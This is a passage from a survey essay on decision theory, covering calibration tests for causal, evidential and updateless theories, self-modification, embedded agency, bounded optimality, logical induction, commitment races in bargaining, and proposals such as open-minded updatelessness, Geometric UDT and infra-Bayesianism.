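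On the design stance, a good procedure is roughly one that achieves high expected utility across a broad range of problems. *On Functional Decision Theory* attributes a similar standard to Yudkowsky and Soares, who measure the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. MacAskill could accept this as an account of good design and still deny that it determines which acts are rational. Demski therefore needs to show that something is wrong with evaluating decision-points alone. He argues that some famous problems have defects we cannot see by looking only at a decision-point.

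### Giving the agent accurate credences

In the version of the smoking lesion problem above, 90% of smokers have the lesion and 10% of non-smokers do. But if everyone in the problem follows CDT, everyone smokes, so the proportion of smokers with the lesion is the same as the proportion of the whole population with it. A follower of CDT who knows this must either disbelieve the statistics or deny that they apply to her. The decision-point is coherent, but no one who follows CDT could be at it with accurate beliefs.

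Demski considers it unfair to give an agent a false description of a problem and then blame her for the result. He suggests two ways to make this complaint precise. Both assume that each call to the decision procedure comes with an observation and that the procedure remembers nothing from earlier calls.

*Observation calibration* requires that, after an observation, the agent's credence in each world equal the true probability that the problem produces that world, given the observation. The requirement doesn't apply to observations with probability 0. The same condition applies to the agent's estimates of utility.

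*Subjective-state calibration* treats the agent's entire state of mind as the observation. The credences in that state must match what is true across all the occasions on which the procedure is called with that state, including when a predictor calls it to make a forecast.

Transparent Newcomb passes the observation test whichever way the agent chooses. A one-boxer always sees a full box and a two-boxer always sees an empty one, and each is right to be certain of what she sees. The two-boxer never sees a full box, so the test does not restrict what she would believe if she did.

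The other test is stricter. At step 1, the predictor calls the procedure on someone who is certain that the box is full. If the agent is a two-boxer, the box is always empty when this happens, so that person's certainty is badly wrong. The predictor can fix this by calling the procedure on someone who only seems to see a full box and has accurate credences about whether the box is really full.

| Procedure and problem | Observation calibration | Subjective-state calibration |
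|---|---|---|
| One-boxer in transparent Newcomb | passes | passes |
| Two-boxer in transparent Newcomb | passes | fails, unless the agent allows for being hypothetical |
| CDT in the smoking lesion problem | fails | fails |

The repair makes CDT recommend taking one box, whether the agent expects to take one or both. If she expects to take one, she will seem to see a full box twice, once in the predictor's reasoning and once in reality. Her credence that she is real is then 1/2, so CDT favours one box, as in Neal's simulation argument, provided she cares about the real agent's money. If she expects to take both, she should be sure that any full box she seems to see is hypothetical, and that taking one box would make the predictor fill the real box. Subjective-state calibration gives an updating agent the self-locating information she needs to choose well.

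It also makes her credences depend on calls that affect nothing. Suppose the predictor imagines the one-boxer seeing a full box ten more times and ignores the results. If we count every call equally, her credence that she is real has to fall from 1/2 to 1/12. The extra calls don't affect observation calibration. Demski also dislikes having to choose a rule for counting calls, because choosing one means taking a side in disputes like the one over Sleeping Beauty.

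He thinks observation calibration is probably the more general condition. Superconditioning lets us redescribe essentially any problem that passes the subjective-state test as one that passes the observation test, but the reverse seems to require weaker predictors. He admits he could come to see the two as equally expressive. If observation calibration is the right test and average utility is the right measure, then one-boxing is better in transparent Newcomb, paying is better in counterfactual mugging, and an updateless procedure with the right prior is optimal.

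Demski argues well against using the smoking lesion to test decision theories. Observation calibration may even let EDT get the problem right. Suppose half of all agents have the lesion, and a slip of the hand reverses 1% of their choices, whether or not they have it. The probability of the lesion is then 0.5 given either act, so EDT values smoking at $501,000 and refraining at $500,000. The slips matter because EDT cannot evaluate an act that has probability 0.

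One drawback of Demski's definition is that it excludes Neal's altered version of the smoking lesion problem, in which the lesion makes people more likely to *use* a decision rule that recommends smoking. Under the definition, the procedure comes from outside the problem, so nothing inside the problem can influence which procedure the agent has. Neal could reasonably object that the procedures real agents use have causes.

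Calibration helps less against MacAskill's bomb case. Someone who would take Left sees a bomb about once in a trillion trillion cases, and when she does, she is right that it is there. The case therefore passes the observation test, but someone who judges acts rather than procedures will still tell her to take Right. Left is the better choice only if we score procedures by their average utility, which MacAskill refuses to do.

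### The missing prior

Demski concedes that updateless theory has a disadvantage. For each problem that passes the observation test, some updateless procedure is optimal, but no single procedure is optimal for all of them, because a decision-point contains the agent's present credences and not her prior.

Suppose the coin in counterfactual mugging had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. A policy of paying would then be worth 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90, compared with $4,950 for a fair coin. If the agent's credences cover only how the coin landed, she is certain of tails in both games. The procedure therefore receives the same input in both, but it should pay in one and refuse in the other. Someone has to build the prior into the procedure or include it in the decision-point alongside her present credences.

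CDT and EDT need only the information at the decision-point, which for CDT must include causal information. They are optimal for fewer problems, but a designer can install them without first deciding what the agent's prior should be. Having to specify a prior matters little for a Bayesian agent that already has one, but it matters more for an agent whose concepts change as it learns, because its original prior may not cover the possibilities it now considers.

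### Agents who know themselves poorly

David Lewis thought a decision theory should also work for agents with inaccurate beliefs about themselves, such as a smoker who has to decide whether to smoke but cannot detect her own craving. In *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), he accepted that the tickle defence might prevent conflicts between EDT and CDT for a fully rational agent, at least if rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought we could also ask what a partly rational agent should do, and whether her way of deciding would guide her correctly.

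In *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, Neth (2023) gives another reason to want a theory that covers imperfect agents. Standard theory attributes no credences to someone with any irrational preferences, although such people plainly have opinions. If we could attribute credences only to perfectly rational agents, decision theory could give no useful advice to the rest of us.

Demski replies that designers do not deliberately design in flaws. He adds that an agent without introspection can learn how she behaves by watching herself over time, which may be all the tickle defence needs. He accepts that calibration is an idealization, since agents can be deeply mistaken and Bayesian updating does not guarantee that they will become calibrated. He thinks the calibration assumption should be replaced by a theory of what agents can learn, which would establish when an agent using a given procedure can come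 to understand the problem it is in.

Lewis's demand is reasonable for people, who must often choose before they have learned much about themselves. It also applies to some machines, because a designer who wants a machine to have accurate beliefs about its own workings may fail to give it those beliefs, and the machine will still need a way to choose.

### Would an agent keep its own procedure?

Another test is whether a decision procedure would recommend keeping itself if the agent could rewrite it at no cost. If it recommends replacing itself, it seems to fail by its own standard.

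An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) would often replace her decision procedure. If Newcomb's predictor is going to examine her next week, she will become a one-boxer today, for the same reason that she would make a binding commitment. If the predictor examined her last week, nothing she does today can affect what is in the boxes, so she will make sure that her successor takes both. The successor therefore has to remember when the change was made, so that it takes one box if the predictor examined it after the change and both if the predictor examined the original agent.

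For a follower of EDT, choosing a successor that takes one box is evidence that the predictor expected this, even if the predictor examined her last week. In counterfactual mugging, she will also choose a successor that pays if she makes the choice before seeing the coin. Once she knows that the coin landed tails, she has no reason to choose such a successor. The table assumes a reliable predictor and compares the successors with an agent who has always been updateless.

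| What has happened when she rewrites herself | CDT's successor | EDT's successor | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's predictor has not yet examined her | one box | one box | one box |
| Newcomb's predictor has already examined her | both boxes | one box | one box |
| She has not seen the coin, and the predictor has not yet examined her | pay | pay | pay |
| She has not seen the coin, but the predictor has already examined her | refuse | pay | pay |
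| She knows that the coin landed tails | refuse | refuse | pay |

Each successor chooses policies using the credences its predecessor had at the time of the change, so it keeps everything the predecessor already knew and ignores what it learns later. Self-modification therefore supports commitments made from now on, but gives no reason to pay someone whose coin has already landed tails. A CDT agent's successor also disregards correlations without causal influence, as its predecessor did.

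An updateless agent has no reason to replace her decision procedure if she can work out the best policy, her utilities and prior stay the same, and the environment rewards only what she would do. She then already follows the policy with the highest expected value under her prior, so no successor can have a better one. If someone offers $1,000 to any agent that deletes its updateless code, the last condition fails and she may well delete it.

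Self-endorsement is weak evidence of quality. A procedure that always returns the first act on a list will keep itself if "change nothing" comes first. Failing the test does not refute CDT either, by Parfit's reasoning, because a follower of CDT who rewrites herself is doing what CDT recommends. The same reasoning applies to the commenter's exchange in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, where someone must decide whether to hire a follower of CDT who might steal from him. If she can "decide to follow FDT" before he makes up his mind, that decision is an act that binds her, and CDT recommends it. A comparison that gives her this option only under FDT is unfair to CDT.

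The test has more force for machines that have not yet been built. For a new machine, "from now on" covers its whole life, and nearly every predictor it meets will examine it after its designer has chosen its procedure. A designer who follows CDT and expects her machine to meet predictors therefore has good reason to build one that keeps commitments and takes one box. She will still base its policy on what she knows at the time, so if she already knows that a certain coin landed tails, she will not build the machine to pay for that result.

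Demski's main objection to treating the best act and the best policy as answers to different questions comes from the naturalist stance. He regards an agent as a collection of related decisions with a continuing purpose, so an account of agency should explain why those decisions do not normally work against each other. An agent who pays to bind herself before a coin toss and would pay to escape afterwards lacks this unity, and separating the two questions does not restore it.

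Demski does not think his argument from unity rules out updating altogether. Two decisions can share a purpose if they aim at the same thing, even when they rest on different beliefs about it. Someone who refuses to pay after tails might say that she always wanted utility in the real world, and has now learned which world that is. Demski speculates that she is treating the coin as a moral question about which world deserves her concern. On this view, a completely updateful agent would treat every fact as a moral question, while a completely updateless agent would have no moral uncertainty. He admits that this picture is unfinished, but it weakens his argument's support for updateless theory, since an agent who refuses to pay can also have a continuing purpose.

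### Agents that are part of the world

The tests so far assume that the agent can represent the problem she faces. A real agent is part of the world she reasons about, but many theories of choice treat her as separate from it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call agents in such theories *dualistic*. Their main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment but is not itself computable, so none of those hypotheses can fully describe a world that contains AIXI.

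Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, sets two requirements for a model of an agent who sees herself as part of nature. *Richness* requires the model to include all of her reasoning and to give her the same attitudes towards facts about herself as towards other facts. *Austerity* requires it to include only what she considers genuinely possible. Both requirements depend on her view of the world, so the model may include angels if she believes in them, but not if she is certain that there are none.

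Leonard Savage's theory, still the standard one in economics, fails both requirements. Savage separated *states*, which the agent does not control, from *consequences*, which she cares about, and treated an act as a function from states to consequences. He proved that if her preferences over acts satisfy certain axioms, they determine her credences and, up to a choice of scale, her utilities. But the proof assumes that she has preferences over every such function.

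The umbrella example has two states, rain and dry, and three consequences: carrying the umbrella, staying dry without it, and getting soaked by the rain. That makes 3² = 9 functions from states to consequences, and the walker can choose only two of them. With ten states and ten consequences, there are ten billion functions. In the umbrella example, one of the functions she can't choose has her soaked by rain on a dry day and dry without an umbrella on a rainy one. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* shows that when states are fully described, the set of all acts must include incoherent ones like this, whose consequences contradict the state. The walker also has no credence about whether she will carry the umbrella, since acts are not states.

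Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied a representation theorem, puts everything into one set of propositions. "It will rain" and "I will carry the umbrella" both have credences and desirabilities. If A and B cannot both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average

U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

After a rain forecast, carrying the umbrella is worth 6 and leaving it at home is worth 2.73. If the walker is 90% confident that she will carry it, going out is worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2.73 ≈ 5.67. This calculation uses her credence about her own act, which Jeffrey's theory allows but Savage's does not. Jeffrey's theory also does not require her to rank acts she thinks absurd.

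This doesn't settle which decision rule she should use. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) point out in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* that Jeffrey's theory is a framework for representing beliefs and desires. Under EDT, the agent chooses the act with the highest desirability, and CDT can use the same framework with a different way of supposing that she acts.

Austerity does restrict the reasons an agent can use. According to a comment beneath the same essay, a strong version excludes some counterfactuals about events the agent is certain will not happen. "You should have chosen the other room" may then have to mean that she should choose differently in similar cases in future. An agent who has updated on tails can no longer use what would have happened after heads as a reason to pay. An updateless agent still can if her model keeps her prior credence in heads, but the model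 then contains a possibility that her observation has ruled out. Functional decision theory has a similar difficulty if the agent already knows what her function returns. If she is still unsure, Herrmann allows her to treat even a logically impossible answer as possible.

Jeffrey's framework does not explain how an agent recognizes her options. Herrmann fills this gap with *desirability tracking*: an agent regards something as under her control if her credence in it follows its desirability. When the walker learns that carrying an umbrella has become the better option, she becomes more confident that she will carry it. Learning that a dry day would be especially pleasant does not make her more confident that it will be dry. So she regards carrying the umbrella as up to her, but not the weather. Complete control requires close tracking, while weaker forms of control cover acts she can only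 try to perform.

Giving an agent credences about her own acts leaves some difficulties unsolved. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a version of AIXI that predicts its own acts together with what it observes, and prove that it still fails in ways that critics had expected of an embedded agent. Herrmann also restricts his account to ideal reasoners and leaves aside whether an agent has the computation and energy her reasoning requires.

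### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian addressed those limits in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They evaluate a program by how well a particular machine does when it runs that program. Let L be the set of programs that machine M can run, E a class of environments and U a measure of performance. A program is *bounded optimal* if it achieves

max over l in L of V(l, M, E, U)

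where V is the expected performance of machine M running program l. Time spent thinking counts against a program whenever the delay makes its acts less useful. The program need not calculate expected utilities, or represent itself at all.

The three walkers with umbrellas show what difference this makes. Following the forecast is worth 7.44, but suppose conditionalizing each morning delays a walker enough to lower her payoff by 1.5. The walker who calculates then gets 5.94, less than the 6 she would get by always carrying an umbrella. The one who learned in childhood to obey the radio gets 7.44 and has the best program. Now suppose that, with probability q, the station has hired a forecaster who is right only 20% of the time. Obeying the radio is then worth 7.44 − 2.88q on average. A walker who knows the forecaster's accuracy and calculates still gets 5.94, because she can do the opposite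 of what a bad forecaster recommends. Calculating is therefore better than obeying the radio if q is above 0.52.

The best program depends on details of the machine and the environment, so strict bounded optimality is a poor source of general constraints. Russell and Subramanian therefore proposed a looser standard, *asymptotic* bounded optimality. A program meets it if, for some constant k, the program does at least as well on a machine k times faster as the best program does on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. Computer scientists usually ignore constant differences in speed in the same way when they compare algorithms.

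The standard takes into account the computation that an updateless procedure uses to choose a policy. No machine could search every policy, even for an agent with only ten yes-or-no observations. A designer might still find a good policy in advance and install it as a simple rule, or build a program that normally updates and considers whole policies only when it has some evidence that someone has predicted it. Russell and Subramanian's environments respond only to what an agent does, so their definition would need extending to cover predictors who run or read the program. Whether updateless reasoning would then be worth any of the machine's time would depend on how often the machine meets such predictors and how much they offer.

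## Mistaken priors, mathematical uncertainty and commitment

An updateless agent can keep acting on its prior long after it has better information, and a repeated counterfactual mugging shows what this can cost. Suppose the predictor tosses the same coin in each of 100 rounds, with the usual stakes of $100 after tails and $10,000 after heads. The coin has either two heads or two tails, and the agent's prior gives each possibility a probability of 1/2.

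Before the first toss, paying in every round has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $10,000 = $495,000. But if the coin has two tails, she knows after the first toss how every later toss will land. She still pays in all 100 rounds, losing $10,000 in total with no chance of winning any of it back.

With a hundred separate fair coins, the policy would have the same ex ante value but much less risk. One heads would cover all her other payments, so she would lose money only if all 100 coins landed tails. With the single coin, she has a 50% chance of losing $10,000.

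In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski (2024) describes a version of counterfactual mugging in which the predictor returns every week, forever, to ask for payment over the same coin toss. An updateless agent always pays. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay at first would feel foolish by the hundredth week. One commenter on the essay would pay every time, and another saw little difference between this case and a single mugging that asks for a recurring payment.

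The $10,000 is a fair price if the prior's even odds match how the predictor picks his coins. Agents who pay then gain $495,000 on average, and those who lose do so only because they drew the worse coin. Paying is the better policy whenever the chance of a two-headed coin is above 1/101. But if the predictor owns only two-tailed coins, every agent who pays loses $10,000, and the even odds were a mistake. The agent sees 100 tails either way, so she cannot tell from the tosses alone whether she was unlucky or had a bad prior.

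Other evidence might justify refusing to pay, and an updateless agent can use it. Suppose her prior gives equal probability to a predictor with a fair mix of coins and a predictor with only two-tailed ones, and a public record shows which he is. Paying only if the record shows a mix has an expected value of $247,500, compared with $242,500 for always paying. She therefore refuses if the record shows only two-tailed coins, without ever revising her prior. Refusing in that case doesn't reduce her payoff in the worlds where the record shows a mix.

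Demski's *Lizard World* example removes that condition. An agent's prior gives equal probability to living on Earth and to living among lizards, who reward anyone whose policy is to choose as an updating agent would. Even though she knows she is on Earth, she refuses an ordinary counterfactual mugging to earn the lizards' reward if it is worth more than $4,950. If her prior gave Lizard World a probability of only 1%, she would still refuse for a reward above about $490,000. Agents need broad priors to learn, and broad priors give some weight to many strange worlds like this one.

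One commenter objected that an ordinary Bayesian can have a silly prior too, for example one that favours a god who rewards people after death for never eating apples. Demski accepts this but thinks updateless agents have the harder problem. An updating agent ignores the lizards once she learns that she lives on Earth, while an updateless agent can still obey them after learning the same thing.

### How early the prior should be

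Wyeth objected in 2025 that updateless theorists do not agree on how far back the prior should go. On the strongest reading, an agent should keep every commitment it would have made at the earliest possible time, when it knew nothing about the universe except what pure reason could establish. That time may even be before the agent existed, since someone may have reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it. Wyeth doubts that an agent can safely commit to any prior short of near-perfect knowledge.

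A later starting point, when the agent knows the basic facts about its world, is less risky. But one can then ask why the agent didn't make its commitments at that time. Wyeth answers that a new agent cannot think through every useful commitment at once, so it has to make some in retrospect. On this view, updateless theory is partly a response to limited computation.

He proposes applying EDT to policies, using everything the agent knows now. A follower of EDT would choose this kind of successor for herself. If she hears about the 100 rounds before the first toss, she adopts the policy of paying and keeps to it, even if the coin turns out to have two tails. If she first hears about the game after seeing tails, she refuses. She can still lose $10,000, but only on a gamble that looked good given all she knew when she accepted it.

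Wyeth acknowledges that this solution is makeshift. A machine that can rewrite itself might do so in its first moments, when it knows almost nothing, and would then have the same problem as an updateless agent. He hopes it would have to do a lot of mathematics before concluding that it should rewrite itself, and could use what it had learned by then. He also considers it unsafe to let a new machine modify itself unless someone can undo the changes and restart it.

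### Uncertainty about mathematics

Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. A real machine may reasonably have credence 1/2 that the trillionth digit of pi is even until it has worked the digit out. A bookmaker with unlimited computing power could exploit such a machine, so immunity to every possible Dutch book is too much to ask. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a weaker standard, *logical induction*, which a machine can meet. It treats the machine's credences as prices in a market:

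1. Each day, the machine sets prices between 0 and 1 for logical sentences. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true.
2. A trader is an efficient program that decides each day which shares to buy and sell. "Efficient" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.
3. Meanwhile, a theorem prover gradually settles sentences. On any day, the trader's holdings have a range of possible values, depending on how the unsettled sentences might turn out.
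4. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed floor but have no upper limit over time.

The machine satisfies the criterion if no efficient trader exploits its prices. Suppose it considered an endless series of claims, each saying that a particular digit of pi is even, and priced every claim at 30 cents although half were true. A trader could keep buying small amounts, wait for the proofs, and make an average of 20 cents a share, so its total profit would grow without limit. The machine's prices must therefore approach 50 cents, unless some efficient program can find a pattern that predicts the digits better.

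The criterion restricts prices only in the long run, so they may be badly wrong on any particular day. This matters if an updateless agent uses an early day's prices to choose its policy.

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) describes a counterfactual mugging that depends on the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. If an even digit counts as tails, then with the usual stakes a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 before the agent calculates the digit. A *logically updateless* agent keeps her early credence of 1/2, so she pays even after calculating that the digit is even. She does this for the sake of a world where the digit is odd, which could not have existed.

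If she plays many such games, each with a different digit, about half the digits will be odd and she will make a large profit. If the predictor uses the same even digit every week, she will lose $5,200 a year for ever. The commenter on Demski's essay would pay every time in the coin game, but he leaned towards never paying in the digit game, because a different digit would be inconsistent with other things he had observed.

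Wyeth's objection to early priors is stronger here, because an agent may follow a foolish strategy forever just because it was once wrong about mathematics. Suppose its early credence in a false conjecture is 0.99. A predictor offers $100 if the conjecture is true, but only to agents who would pay $1,000 after seeing it refuted. Under the early credence, the expected value of agreeing to pay is 0.99 × $100 − 0.01 × $1,000 = $89. The agent will therefore pay $1,000 each time someone makes the offer, even though it has read and understood the refutation.

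Commenters on both essays suggested that an agent should update on mathematics but not on what it observes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and would still pay after an unlucky coin toss. But it would miss the gains from muggings that depend on mathematics, which one supporter expects to be rare. Soto replies that philosophers have long doubted that the two kinds of information can be sharply distinguished. He also thinks that other agents might not respect the same distinction, so an agent could still lose by working out something they wanted it to know. He and Demski built an updateless framework that learns mathematics by logical induction, but it left open which facts an agent should update on.

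### Committing before thinking

Bargaining is a more likely setting for such problems than muggings by a predictor. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve. Suppose a driver's utility is 0 if only the other swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. She can commit to driving straight by throwing her steering wheel out of the window. The other driver will see this and swerve, unless he has already committed to driving straight too.

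Suppose that if she waits, he will throw out his wheel first and she will have to swerve, which is worth −1. If she throws out her wheel now, he may be throwing out his at the same moment. If she gives this a probability c, committing is worth −10c, so she should commit whenever c is below 0.1. But if both drivers reason this way, and each thinks there is only a 5% chance that the other is about to commit, both throw out their wheels and crash.

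*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) generalizes this to agents who choose entirely by expected consequences. Such agents do not care whether their present options result from someone else's past malice, so they give in to anyone who has already made a credible threat. Each therefore wants to commit before the others do. They also have reason to learn and think more before committing, but the race pushes them to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best.

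An updateless agent can join this race to commit first without physically binding herself, because choosing a policy by an early prior has the effect of an early commitment. Even thinking about an opponent can leave an agent worse off. If she works out that he will drive straight, her best response is to swerve, and he may have chosen to drive straight because he predicted that she would reason this way.

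Soto concludes that there is a general trade-off in letting later acts depend on later information. Doing so helps an agent respond to the facts, but it also lets others influence her by controlling or predicting those facts. She can avoid the trade-off when she knows exactly where each piece of information will be useful. For example, if she needs the trillionth digit of pi only for a television quiz, she can plan to work it out during the quiz and forget it afterwards. Usually she does not know in advance where information will be useful. She also cannot learn everything first and then decide what to ignore, since that decision would depend on what she had learned. According to Soto, the agent has to rely on her prior, and no rule gives the right answer for every prior.

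Yudkowsky replied that updateless agents don't need to avoid information. For them, learning means responding to new information as their past selves would have wanted, so it does not by itself weaken their position. Soto agreed and said his argument already assumed this. The agent may learn whatever she likes, but her prior still has to determine which of her acts will depend on what she learns. Agents with different priors will choose different dependencies, and their policies may clash.

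Another commenter suggested that an updateless driver would discourage bullying by sometimes driving straight at someone who had thrown out his steering wheel. Suppose the fair alternative is to toss a coin for who swerves, which is worth −0.5 to each driver. If she drives straight with a probability above 0.05, the bully expects less than −0.5 and would have done better to toss the coin. At 0.05 her expected utility is −1.45, compared with −1 if she always swerves. The extra loss of 0.45 is worth accepting if it deters most bullies.

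Deterrence works less well when agents disagree about what is fair. If two AIs each consider 60% of a resource their fair share and commit to punishing anyone who offers less, each will punish the other. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems to be clever enough to avoid such outcomes. Soto doubts this because the difficulty grows with the players' abilities, as it does when someone plays Go against a copy of herself. Better reasoning helps the players find agreements, but also ways to get more for themselves.

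The debate remains open. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an agent can resist such influence by not simulating its opponent until it has committed. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but maintained that the proposal could keep a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

A more modest approach is to limit the damage when commitments clash. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, by the Center on Long-Term Risk, studies changes in bargaining strategy that leave all parties better off whatever their original strategies were. The two drivers could fit bumpers that make a crash only half as bad, but keep choosing as if a crash were still worth −10. The bumpers help both drivers in a crash without changing who swerves. The agenda warns that AIs might first commit to strategies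 that rule out such improvements.

### Letting the prior change

LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a family of proposals that let an agent change her probabilities in some ways without fully updating on the evidence. In the original proposal, Macé, Clifton and Kollin's *Open-minded updatelessness*, an agent who discovers a possibility she had never thought of should work out what prior she ought to have had at the start. She should then follow the policy that this revised prior recommends from among those consistent with what she has already done.

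Their example is a game of Chicken in which Alice's opponent moves first and can predict her perfectly. A normal opponent swerves if he predicts that Alice would respond to a dare by driving straight, and dares her if he predicts that she would swerve. A "crazy" opponent dares her regardless of what she would do. Alice has never considered the crazy kind, so she plans to drive straight. Then her opponent dares her, and it occurs to her that he might be crazy. If she decides that her prior should have given each kind a probability of 1/2, her options are as follows.

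| Alice's response to a dare | Normal opponent | Crazy opponent | Value by the revised prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Drive straight | 0 | −10 | −5 |

She should therefore swerve, as she should whenever the revised prior gives the crazy kind a probability above 1/10. A *closed-minded* Alice would ignore the new possibility and crash into a crazy opponent.

Open-mindedness also gives a normal opponent a way to exploit her. He can predict that a dare will make her think of crazy opponents and swerve, so he dares her. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always follow the policy that is best by her revised prior and also avoid this kind of exploitation. They define a more guarded version of open-mindedness, which returns to the old policy whenever revising it would make the agent exploitable. In this example, an agent using the guarded version drives straight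 and risks a crash. They prefer the first version and accept that clever opponents will sometimes exploit it.

The proposal also needs a rule for revising priors. A popular rule keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged, but critics reply that discovering a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Adding hypotheses midway can also interfere with learning. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that one formal method for adding them loses the standard guarantee that a Bayesian's opinions will eventually merge with the true hypothesis. They offer a version that keeps a form of this guarantee.

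Open-mindedness in this sense does not help the agent in the 100-round mugging, because she knew about both coins from the start. Demski therefore considers a stronger requirement, *Eventual Learning*. It requires the agent to act at each time on a prior that incorporates her evidence up to some earlier point. That point keeps moving forward, so she can ignore a fact for a while but must eventually take it into account.

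Suppose she acts on the result of the first toss only after round 20. If the coin has two tails, she loses $2,000 instead of $10,000. If it has two heads, the predictor rewards her only for the rounds in which she would have paid, so she gets $200,000 instead of $1,000,000. Her policy is worth $99,000 ex ante, compared with $495,000 for paying every time. With a shorter delay, she risks losing less but gives up more ex ante value, and Eventual Learning does not determine how long the delay should be.

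Demski does not firmly endorse Eventual Learning as a norm, but he argues that some updating of this kind is reasonable when we are unsure which prior is correct. He imagines people building an updateless AI who want it to use their own prior. They have narrowed that prior down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe, and the AI will be able to find out which is right. They would surely want it to act on what it finds. Demski thinks people are in a similar position themselves, since they are still working out which prior they should endorse.

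A critic in the discussion replied that there is no boundary between safe and unsafe updates, since a predictor could also punish an agent for learning which prior to endorse. Demski answered that an agent can pay in some rounds and refuse in others, gaining part of the benefit of each approach. The critic accepted this but pointed out that the agent must still choose between them in each round.

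An agent that revises its prior might also want to rewrite itself to prevent future revisions. Demski wrote in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that an updateless agent would keep its procedure either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched such results for several versions of updateless theory.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) offers a more definite proposal. His example is an AI whose designers know that people value either puppies or rainbows and consider the two equally likely. The AI will know which within three seconds of starting up. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows.

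The best policy depends on whether people care about what the AI would have done if their values had been different. Demski calls values that extend to other possible worlds in this way *nosy neighbours*.

| Policy | Only the actual world counts | Both possible worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whatever people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |

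If only the actual world counts, an updateless AI makes whatever people value, just as an updating one would. If both worlds count, it makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies.

Geometric UDT treats the two hypotheses about human values as parties to a negotiation. If they fail to agree, the AI falls back on the policy an updating agent would follow. Geometric UDT looks for policies that improve on this fallback under both hypotheses, and chooses the one that maximizes the product of their gains, which is the mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. In the second column of the table, making more rainbows means making fewer puppies, so no such improvement exists. The AI therefore makes whatever people value, and its expected utility is 95 instead of 100.

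The hypotheses can trade if circumstances are different. Suppose rainbows are twice as easy to make in the world where people value puppies, and puppies are twice as easy to make in the world where they value rainbows. The AI can then make rainbows in the first world and puppies in the second, raising the puppy hypothesis from 90 to 180 and the rainbow hypothesis from 100 to 200. An updating AI would miss this trade because it stops caring about the other world once it knows which one it is in.

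In counterfactual mugging, whether the AI pays depends on how the designer divides up the prior. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying loses money under tails and gains money only under heads, so the AI refuses. It would pay if the predictor also offered a second game on the same toss with heads and tails reversed, because it would then pay $100 and receive $10,000 under each hypothesis.

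According to Demski, the chosen policy still maximizes expected utility under some prior, but not necessarily under the AI's *honest* prior, which expresses its actual credences. He calls the substitute a *fair* prior because it prevents the AI from completely ignoring any hypothesis. A commenter objected that if people really care equally about both worlds, making rainbows everywhere is the right answer. Demski replied that people have true values, even if they are unsure what these are, and would want a guarantee that the AI will not disregard them.

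The guarantee has a further drawback. If the utilities under two hypotheses are exactly opposed, any gain under one is a loss under the other, so every acceptable policy has a gain of zero under both. The product of all the gains is then zero for every acceptable policy, and Geometric UDT gives no reason to prefer one that produces gains under the remaining hypotheses. A broad prior may well contain such pairs.

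### Planning for the worst case

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop in 2020, drops the assumption that an agent must assign a probability to every hypothesis. The agent averages over uncertainty that it can assign probabilities to. For the rest, called *Knightian* uncertainty, it considers a set of possible models and judges each policy by the model in which that policy does worst.

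Planning for the worst case can easily lead an agent to abandon her plans. Suppose she considers two models, A and B, that each assign an observation a probability of 1/2. If she doesn't make the observation, she gets 10 under A and 0 under B. If she does, she must then choose between two acts.

| Act | Payoff under A | Payoff under B | Worst value of the whole plan | Worst value after the observation |
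|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

At the start, B is the worse model for both plans, and X is the better act. If she makes the observation and forgets about the other branch, Y looks better. The infra-Bayesian update prevents this reversal by keeping a record of what each model implied for the branch that did not occur. Formally, the agent evaluates a payoff function f under each model as

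λ × E(f) + b

where E(f) is the expected payoff, λ is the weight of the branches that remain, and b is the value of those she has ruled out. After the observation, λ is 1/2 under both models, and b is 5 under A and 0 under B. X is still worth 3 in the worst case and Y is still worth 2, so she keeps to her plan.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first reinforcement learning agent of this kind, for problems with finitely many outcomes. It stores only the models that could ever determine a worst case. At each step it computes the worst-case value of every policy on a list, samples an act from the best one, and updates. When it has a single model and no Knightian uncertainty, it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent.

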